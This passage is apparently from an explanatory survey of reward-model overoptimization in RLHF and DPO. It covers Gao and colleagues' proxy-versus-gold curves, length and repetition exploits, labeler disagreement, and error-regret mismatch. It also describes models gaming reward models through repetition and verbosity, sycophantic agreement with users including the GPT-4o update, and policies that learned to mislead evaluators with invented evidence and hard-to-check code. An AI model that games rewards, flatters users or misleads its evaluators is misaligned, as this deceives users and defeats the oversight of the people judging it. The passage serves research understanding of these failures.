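Besides the data, DPO's method of optimization may also be a cause. According to *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the method is sensitive to length because the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer gives training more terms to adjust than a short one. A modified version that reduces this effect shortened outputs by 10% to 40% and performed better than existing methods, especially on reasoning.

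### Repetition and verbosity in 2026

Newer policies and graders have not ended the problem. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) trained a model to compare two answers, critique them and choose the better one. Rewarding only the final choice was not enough, because the model could guess correctly and give bad reasons. They therefore also rewarded critiques that resembled human-written ones, using another language model to judge the resemblance.

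At first they measured recall, the share of the human critic's points that also appeared in the model's critique. In a check on 49 examples, recall had been the most accurate measure they tried. But recall does not penalize extra points, and in training the model wrote far too many critiques. Its reward rose while its performance on benchmarks fell.

The researchers switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's points that match a human one. This worked for a while, but in longer runs the model began to repeat the same critiques. Its outputs became too long, and the reward for critiques rose while the reward for choosing the better answer fell.

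Repetition could raise a critique's F1 score if the judge counted every copy as a separate match. Suppose a person made two points, and the model makes four, of which one matches. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.33. If the model states the matching point five more times, precision rises to 6/9 and F1 to 0.57, although the critique contains nothing new. The reward was 1 for any F1 above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the repetition would raise the reward from 0 to 1. The researchers responded by telling the judge to check first whether the model had repeated the same argument.

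Stories can become repetitive too. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write fiction and measured n-gram repetition, which tracks how often the same short sequences of words recur. The score rose from 11.51 before training to 13.58 when an LLM judge graded each story against a fixed rubric. It fell to 7.52 when the judge instead compared pairs of stories on one criterion at a time and the researchers added new criteria as training went on.

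Motwani and colleagues attribute the increase in repetition to judges not being sensitive to repeated wording, but they did not test this by showing a judge the same story with and without repetition. The new method changed both the form of the judgments and the order of the criteria, so it is impossible to tell from the three scores which change mattered. The increase was fairly small, about 18%, and the model trained on the fixed rubric still beat the original in 57.5% of comparisons on one fiction benchmark. Repetition can evidently increase while other aspects of the writing improve.

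A stronger judge did not prevent verbosity either. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to grade answers to problems in mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. They report that policies trained on its grades wrote outputs 30% longer than policies whose rewards came partly from fixed rules, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct. The gap was larger in some comparisons. Policies trained from Llama-3.1-8B averaged 203 tokens per output with GPT-5's grades and 142 with the researchers' own mixture of rewards, a difference of 43%. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 1,462 and 986, a difference of 48%.

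Some of the additional text may have been useful, since the policies trained with GPT-5 wrote the longest outputs in the experiment and received the highest scores for conversation, but GPT-5 also gave those scores. Other learned graders did not always increase length. When Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B against three reward models and a smaller LLM judge, outputs were shorter than the original average of 153 tokens in every case.

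The outputs in these experiments were mostly answers to single prompts. Dialogue models can also repeat what they said in earlier turns.

### When longer answers are better

A longer answer can be a better one. Singhal and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about which mixture a strong magnet can separate. Before training, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups, with no explanation. After training, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, and explained why a magnet would not separate the other mixtures.

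Another question was why adults don't roll out of bed. The model's original answer was a single sentence about muscle memory. After training, it wrote seven sentences, one of which gave the risk of falling out of bed as a reason people don't fall out. It concluded that staying in bed was "mostly a matter of choice and comfort".

Sorting answers by length cannot distinguish these two cases, because both moved to a longer group and any reward they gained by moving counts as a gain from length. The 98% figure for WebGPT therefore means that the reward model gave almost no extra reward for better answers of the same length, not that 98% of the improvement was worthless.

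*ODIN* instead compares methods at equal length. It trained many policies with different settings, plotted each policy's GPT-4 score against its average length, and compared the best score each method achieved at each length. A method therefore gains no advantage just by writing more. *ODIN* applied the same principle to its human ratings and told raters to consider brevity. This approach is fair to short answers, but it requires many training runs, and two policies with the same average length can still divide their words differently between easy and hard questions.

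A simpler check is to report length alongside quality. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba compared a policy trained with their critique-writing model as the reward to one trained with a grader that had learned only from final choices. Four LLM judges preferred the first policy's answers 52% of the time on average and the second's 39%, with the rest tied. The first policy's answers were also shorter, so a preference for longer answers cannot explain the result.

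None of these controls measures repetition directly. Two 300-token answers can contain very different amounts of content. An n-gram score detects repeated wording, but it misses a point restated in new words, and it can penalize a story for using a refrain.

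## Measuring the point where score and quality part

To find when training begins to do harm, researchers save copies of the policy during training and score each copy with both the proxy reward and a gold reward that was not used in training. They then plot both scores against the policy's distance from the reference model. Overoptimization begins where the gold reward starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

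Researchers usually measure the distance as KL divergence. Training steps would be a poor substitute because how much a step changes the policy depends on the settings, and best-of-n sampling has no training steps. Many plots use the square root of the KL divergence. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that the reward rose almost linearly with this square root for much of training. They explain that when a policy changes slightly, the reward grows in proportion to the change, but the KL divergence grows with its square, so the reward grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

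### Human preference rises, then falls

Stiennon and colleagues drew such a curve for the policies they had deliberately overtrained on Reddit summaries, using human judgments as the gold reward. For each policy, they measured how often labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones and compared that rate with the reward model's prediction.

The labelers' preference for the summaries rose at first, then fell further and further below the reward model's prediction. Eventually the model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference, so people were less likely to prefer a summary with a higher score.

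Selecting summaries by ROUGE, a fixed word-overlap formula, produced a similar curve, so quality can peak even when the score isn't learned. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling with n up to 2,048, the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked at a smaller n than those chosen by the reward models, and at a much lower quality.

Measuring such curves with human votes is expensive because quality changes little from one point to the next. Suppose people prefer one policy's summaries 65% of the time and a later policy's 62% of the time. It takes about 2,000 comparisons per policy to be reasonably sure that this difference is not due to chance, and a curve needs many policies.

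### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by treating a reward model's scores as the truth. Their gold model was the reward model from InstructGPT, which has 6 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts). The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts.
2. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred.
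3. The researchers trained proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimized against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and the gold model scored the results.

The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment that tested its effect. The labels contained no noise, whereas human labelers often disagree. Any gap between proxy and gold scores therefore arose because the proxy had not fully learned the gold model's standard.

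One prompt in the experiment asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. Gold scores for a single prompt vary erratically like this, and only the average over many prompts forms a smooth curve.

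### Two formulas for the gold reward

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's average gold reward to zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The logarithm is natural. The researchers fit α and β to the measurements separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold reward rises, and β sets how fast the gains erode as the policy moves away.

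The peak lies where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α / 2β

Putting this value back into the formula gives a peak height of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, which means that the peak lies at

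d = e^(α/β − 1)

and its height is β times that distance.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The table shows the gold reward up to and beyond this peak.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
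| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, 16 answers bring about four-fifths of the possible gain, and going from 1,400 answers to 60,000 loses only 7% of it. The curve is so flat that the exact peak is hard to locate, but a small overshoot also loses little of the gain. Losing all of it would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit, and the policy behind the Reddit template had reached about 250 nats.

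Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes, not by deriving them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold reward well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right at the start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. A version without this defect made substantially worse predictions at larger distances.

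Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to reach the same gold reward and to overoptimize, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. The methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy score instead of KL divergence, although reinforcement learning then peaks at a somewhat higher gold reward. Stiennon and colleagues had observed a similar pattern with human judges, who rated PPO and best-of-n summaries as similar in quality at the same average proxy reward, even though the PPO policy had a larger KL divergence.

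### Not every flawed proxy produces a peak

Random error in the proxy would not by itself make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, the gold reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy score. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but the gold reward keeps rising.

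A peak therefore requires some other kind of error. Gao and colleagues mainly blame distribution shift, which weakens the link between proxy and gold reward as the policy changes. In their example, a proxy may keep rewarding longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an even simpler harmless flaw. If a proxy adds the same constant to every gold score, it still ranks outputs perfectly, so best-of-n cannot do systematic damage. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among outputs without training the policy. With these methods, the gold reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. The rise and fall is common in experiments, but an imperfect reward model does not always produce it.

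### Reward-model size, data and policy size

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger proxies led to better results. They kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, and varied only the size of the proxy. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every proxy, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Small changes in β matter because the peak depends on it exponentially. For example, with invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at about 20 nats and its height is 0.90. Reducing β by a tenth, to 0.18, moves the peak to 35 nats and raises it to 1.07.

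More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. A proxy that guesses at random has a pairwise loss of 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons reduced this to 0.686, and training on them four times reduced it to 0.684, whereas 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Larger proxies did not have a clearly lower threshold, though the researchers warn that this contradicts some of their other internal results. They found no simple rule for how α and β change with the amount of data.

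Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for that missing rule. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with each. The following formula fit these peaks closely, where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants:

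peak gold reward = a + b√(log M)

Returns diminish quickly under this formula. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 150 million would add only about three-quarters as much gold reward as going from 600 to 300,000, though both increases multiply the data by 500.

Aouad and colleagues also derived this relationship from a simplified mathematical model, in which the distance that a proxy can usefully support grows with log M. Doubling the data then justifies only about 0.7 nats of additional distance. The experiment supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M itself. Part of the benefit of more data may also come from the variety of prompts, because the researchers added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each. The smallest dataset covered only two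 prompts and the largest a thousand. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy overoptimized about as much as a smaller one. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, trained against the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers caution that much more capable policies might exploit a reward model in ways that break the pattern.

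In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given KL distance, and its effect resembled stopping training early. Lambert instead writes in his textbook that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance. Gao and colleagues note that their result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### A second reward model as a check

Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model (they call it a preference model) on each half. They then trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. This check needs neither new human votes nor a larger gold model. In the main experiment, both reward models had 52 billion parameters, and the policies ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

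The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher average scores than the model used for checking, because the policy had begun to exploit errors that only the training model made. Training against smaller preference models eventually produced policies that the 52-billion-parameter model scored poorly, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxies are more robust.

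This divergence shows when the training score has become too high, not when quality peaks. The checking model's score can keep rising for some time after it falls behind the training score, and the policy may still be improving.

The test also misses any error that both models share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, who often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Both models could therefore reward invented links, and their scores would then rise together. The test limited answers to 32 tokens, which left little room for padding.

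### Overoptimization in direct methods

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model, so they produce no proxy score to plot, but researchers can still plot quality against distance. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven settings for how far the policy could move. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones.

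With all three methods, quality rose and then fell. When the settings let the policy move far from its starting point, quality often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was less prone to the problem, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. Correcting for length changed the curve, but quality still rose and then fell, so longer summaries were not the only cause.

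Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit these curves well, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. But a simple quadratic in d, the shape they found for best-of-n, fit about equally well, so the results confirm the rise and fall without showing which formula describes it best. Researchers have continued to use the same plot for direct methods. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), for example, plots a gold reward model's preferences against the square root of the KL divergence.

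Rafailov and colleagues explain that a policy can overoptimize even without a reward model to exploit, because the comparisons leave much of its behavior undetermined. Suppose one labeler prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated C. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B change relative to each other. The loss is lowest when the policy gives each of them 50%, but it is just as low when both shrink toward zero together and the policy nearly always writes C. In a small artificial task, the researchers saw all three methods shift probability to answers outside the data in this way.

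### When the gold reward is itself a proxy

The curves of Gao and colleagues show how the scores of small reward models diverge from those of a larger "gold" model, but the gold model can also be wrong. In the riddle, it scored the pothole above the sponge, although a sponge is the usual answer. It was trained on human comparisons of fairly ordinary answers, so it was also extrapolating when it scored strange ones. Its scores are probably least reliable past the peak, where the policy has changed most.

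The gold model and the proxies also all started from GPT-3 models. Gao and colleagues list such correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not carry over to human judgment. If a proxy and the gold model share a weakness, a policy that exploits it raises both scores, and the plot shows an improvement. The measured peak may then come after people would notice a decline.

Human ratings are also an imperfect gold standard, since the 2019 policy that copied sentences would have looked like a success on such a plot.

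Gold models remain useful for detecting large failures. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies on grades from small LLM judges with 1.7 billion parameters and used a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. All the policies eventually earned very high grades from the small judges, while their grades from the gold judge declined. A widening gap like this is good evidence of reward hacking, but a small gap is weaker evidence that there is none, because a policy can also learn to fool the gold judge.

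A developer training a new model has no gold reward and sees only the proxy score, which keeps rising after gold reward has peaked. The formulas cannot locate that peak in advance, because α and β are fitted to gold scores and change with the reward model and its data. Other training statistics may not help either. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between the quality of a policy's summaries and how accurately the policy ranked the answers in human comparisons.

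Developers can ask people to judge saved copies of the policy at intervals, but a gap between these judgments and the reward model's scores can have causes other than overoptimization. When Bai and colleagues did this, their preference model predicted a much larger improvement than the crowdworkers reported. Overoptimization was part of the reason, but the conversations also differed. During training, the policy wrote single replies at the end of conversations produced by other models, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies they were testing. When the researchers had the preference model score the crowdworkers' conversations, a significant part of the gap disappeared.

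## Why learned reward models are easy to fool

A reward model can mislead a policy for two reasons. The people who compared the outputs may have chosen badly, in which case even a reward model that fitted their choices perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. Or their choices may have been sound, but the reward model learned a rule from them that fails on other text. More comparisons can correct a badly learned rule, but not a bias that the raters share.

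### Disagreement between labelers

Ziegler and colleagues had labelers pick the best of four outputs, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Agreement involving the hired labelers was lower, between 38% and 46%. The paper's main text says researchers and labelers agreed on 38% of choices between cheerful continuations and 46% of choices between Reddit summaries. However, a table in the appendix gives those figures for pairs of labelers, and puts agreement between researchers and labelers at 44% for continuations and 38% for summaries.

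Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to choose between two summaries, so chance agreement was 50%. The labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the Reddit comparisons used for training and on 66.9% of comparisons between news summaries. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 100, the 2019 researchers score 47, and the 2019 rates of 38% and 46% become 17 and 28. The 2020 labelers score 44 on Reddit posts and 34 on news. The tasks differed, but closer training and supervision probably explain much of the improvement.

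Some disagreement comes from the task itself. One summary may be accurate but leave out the main point, while another covers everything but gets a name wrong, and people can honestly disagree about which is worse. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same policy. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that many disagreements were oversights rather than differences of taste.

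Random disagreement among labelers does limited harm, because a reward model fitted to thousands of choices averages much of it out. When Stiennon and colleagues removed labels that the labelers were unsure of, or dropped the workers who agreed least with the researchers, the reward model generally did not improve. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the three had erred independently and equally often on every comparison, the majority would have reached 81%. The shortfall may mean labelers tended to make the same mistakes, or that some comparisons were hard for everyone.

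Mistakes that most raters share do not average out. One example is the 2019 labelers' preference for copied sentences. Another, which researchers have studied much more, is a preference for answers that agree with the user.

### Preference data that favor agreement

Sycophancy is when a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When users questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologized and changed it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

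Sharma and colleagues tested whether human feedback encourages this by analyzing 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features alone. It was right on 71.3% of pairs it had not seen, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

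Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer was chosen, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The comparisons therefore reward agreement somewhat, along with other features. The method shows only which features correlate with being chosen, and it depends on GPT-4 having labeled them correctly.

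In a more direct test, the researchers used the reward model that had helped to train Claude 2 to score answers that endorsed or corrected 266 common misconceptions. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but it scored lower on 45% of the hardest misconceptions. These endorsements were unusually persuasive because a similar reward model had rated each one the best of 4,096 attempts.

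Crowdworkers also compared the endorsements of the misconceptions with the explained corrections. They did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder, because they sometimes could not tell which answer was true. Flattery cannot explain that result, since the endorsed beliefs were not their own.

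Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling reduced two of the three forms that the researchers measured. During reinforcement learning, the policy gave increasingly biased feedback and repeated more of the user's mistakes, but it was already sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

The study also did not establish how often the agreement people rewarded was deserved. To examine this question, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it, from challenge to explicit agreement. They applied this method to Anthropic's comparisons, to votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, and to Community Alignment, a dataset collected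 from people in five countries.

The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

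Much of the preference for agreement appears in cases where the user was right. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favored agreement, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the claim that raters generally want flattery, and that the result depends on who the raters are and what instructions they get. Chatbot Arena voters may favor agreement the most because they judge replies to their own messages.

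### Persuasive wrong answers

Raters can also approve a wrong answer because they don't notice the error. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes such errors harder to catch. They used two tasks with known correct answers so that they could check people's verdicts.

In the reading task, the policy received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and had to pick one and argue for it. Thirty-five evaluators, all experienced readers, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from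 the model before or after training.

The researchers trained the policies with PPO. For the reading task they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. This reward predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

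Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but evaluators approved more of them. The table shows the results before and after training. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
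| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a question with two answers is worse than chance. Evaluators kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions. They spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for most evaluators, between 71% and 90% depending on the experiment.

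After training, the model contradicted itself less often when arguing for wrong answers and cited more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. The problem therefore came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

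Time pressure probably made the effect larger, because nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. It cannot be the whole explanation, since the judgments behind the first reading reward came from people who had no time limit. The programming experiment shows what happens when the reward is as shallow as a hurried evaluator's checks, rather than a fault in a learned reward model. The policies were also small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters.

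Any reader could see the failure in the earlier examples of broken text. Here, human approval rose along with the reward, so a developer who used quick human ratings as the gold reward would have recorded an improvement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made this kind of mistake with GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

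OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted rewards at once. It believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's first notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the error as too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who rates an answer straight away does not yet know whether the advice was good.

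The ratings are a plausible cause, but the evidence is limited. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings.

OpenAI's account is clearer about why its checks failed. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small share of users seemed to like the new model. Such trials track thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so this one relied on much the same judgments as the new reward. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

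### Scoring text unlike the training data

Even if raters never made a mistake, the reward model would learn only from the outputs they compared, and training then changes the policy so that it writes different ones. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from 2018, identified this distribution shift as a central difficulty, because machine learning models usually make meaningful predictions only on inputs like those in their training data. The policy also suffers from distribution shift, but developers can sometimes repair it with further training, which requires a reward model that still works.

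*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the outputs it learned from and how well it predicts them on the optimized policy's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues measured a similar gap for ROUGE, a word-overlap formula. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from a model trained only to imitate people, but on about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a policy trained with human feedback. Their reward models agreed with labelers on 62% of comparisons between the trained policy's summaries, which people also found hard to tell apart.

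More comparisons of the old outputs do not necessarily help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that fitting a reward model to the original policy's outputs gives an inconsistent estimate for the updated policy, meaning one that does not converge to the right values however much data of the same kind researchers add. A reward model with limited capacity has to accept some errors, and fitting keeps them small on outputs that are common in the training data rather than on those the updated policy produces.

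Fresh comparisons on the new outputs address this directly, but they also create a loop in which the reward model shapes the policy and the policy determines which outputs the reward model learns from next. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that errors can accumulate in this loop. Once the policy stops producing varied answers, raters have no better alternative to choose, so their feedback can no longer correct the error.

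### Too little data, too small a model

Even on familiar text, a reward model has few examples to learn from. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, gaining 5 points from data alone would take about 23 times as many comparisons, or roughly 1.5 million instead of 64,000.

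The same reward models were good at some difficult distinctions. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the original higher in 92.9% of cases, and the model with 6.7 billion did so in 97.2%. The two models also recognized small improvements made by labelers 79.4% and 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% achieved by other people, although they did worse when the improvement shortened the summary. Yet an earlier version from the same project had given high scores to the misspelled template that ended in "pls halp". Being able to tell ordinary summaries apart evidently does not protect a reward model against kinds of text that never appeared in the comparisons it was trained on.

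### Many qualities in one number

Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to consider whether a summary captured the essence of the post and whether it was clear, accurate, concise, true to the post's purpose and similar to it in style. Labelers then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The loss used to fit the reward model included only which summary won, not which quality decided the choice or how sure the labeler was.

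The reward model has to infer people's reasons from many comparisons, and several explanations often fit. If the chosen summary is more accurate, better written and more detailed than the other, the choice is equally good evidence that people value each of those qualities. Because the reward model combines all qualities into a single score, strength in one can also make up for weakness in another. If comparisons show that people accept slightly clumsy wording to get an important fact, the model may learn how much weight to give style relative to facts and apply that weighting to cases no one considered, such as an answer so polished that its style outweighs a serious error.

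Features that merely accompany quality also make reward models easy to fool. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists length, formatting and agreement with the user among the features that reward models wrongly associate with high reward. These features are easier to detect than quality itself, so reward models tend to learn them.

A hypothetical example shows how agreement could become such a cue even if raters are unbiased. Take 100 comparisons in which a user makes a claim, one answer agrees and the other disagrees. Raters always choose the correct answer, and users are right 90 times. A reward model that always scored agreement higher, without checking the claim, would match the raters in 90 comparisons and be wrong in the 10 where the user was wrong. To do better, it would have to detect false claims, which is far harder to learn and would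 improve its accuracy by only 10 percentage points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that when a dataset is full of valid claims, agreement may be rewarded for good reasons, but a model may still learn that agreement itself earns reward.

### Low average error, large loss

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that they kept out of its training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2024) proved that a good result on such a test does not guarantee that a policy trained against the reward model will also be good. They call this problem error–regret mismatch. Error is the reward model's average mistake on text like its training data, and regret is how much less gold reward the trained policy gets than the best possible policy.

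The mismatch arises because an average counts each output in proportion to how often it appears. The error on a particular output can be as large as

average error / share of the data

without raising the average any further. If the average error is 0.1, an output that makes up half the data can be off by at most 0.2. An output that makes up a millionth of the data could be off by 100,000. A very small average error would still guarantee low regret, but for rare text it would have to be impractically small.

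The numbers in this example are invented. A policy writes three kinds of answer to a prompt, and the reward model makes small mistakes on two of them and a large one on the third.

| Kind of answer | Share of the data | Gold reward | Reward model's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Excellent | just under 40% | 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Broken | one in a million | −5 | 6 | 11 |

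The broken answers raise the average error only from 0.1 to 0.10001. Ordinary test comparisons would probably not reveal the flaw either. The reward model ranks excellent answers above plain ones every time, and a test of 60,000 comparisons, with 120,000 answers, would have only an 11% chance of including at least one broken answer.

A policy that maximizes the proxy reward will write only broken answers, which gives it a proxy reward of 6 and a gold reward of −5. The best policy would write only excellent answers and earn a gold reward of 2, so the regret is 7. The average gold reward before training was about 1.4, so training made the policy much worse even though the reward model was nearly perfect on its own data.

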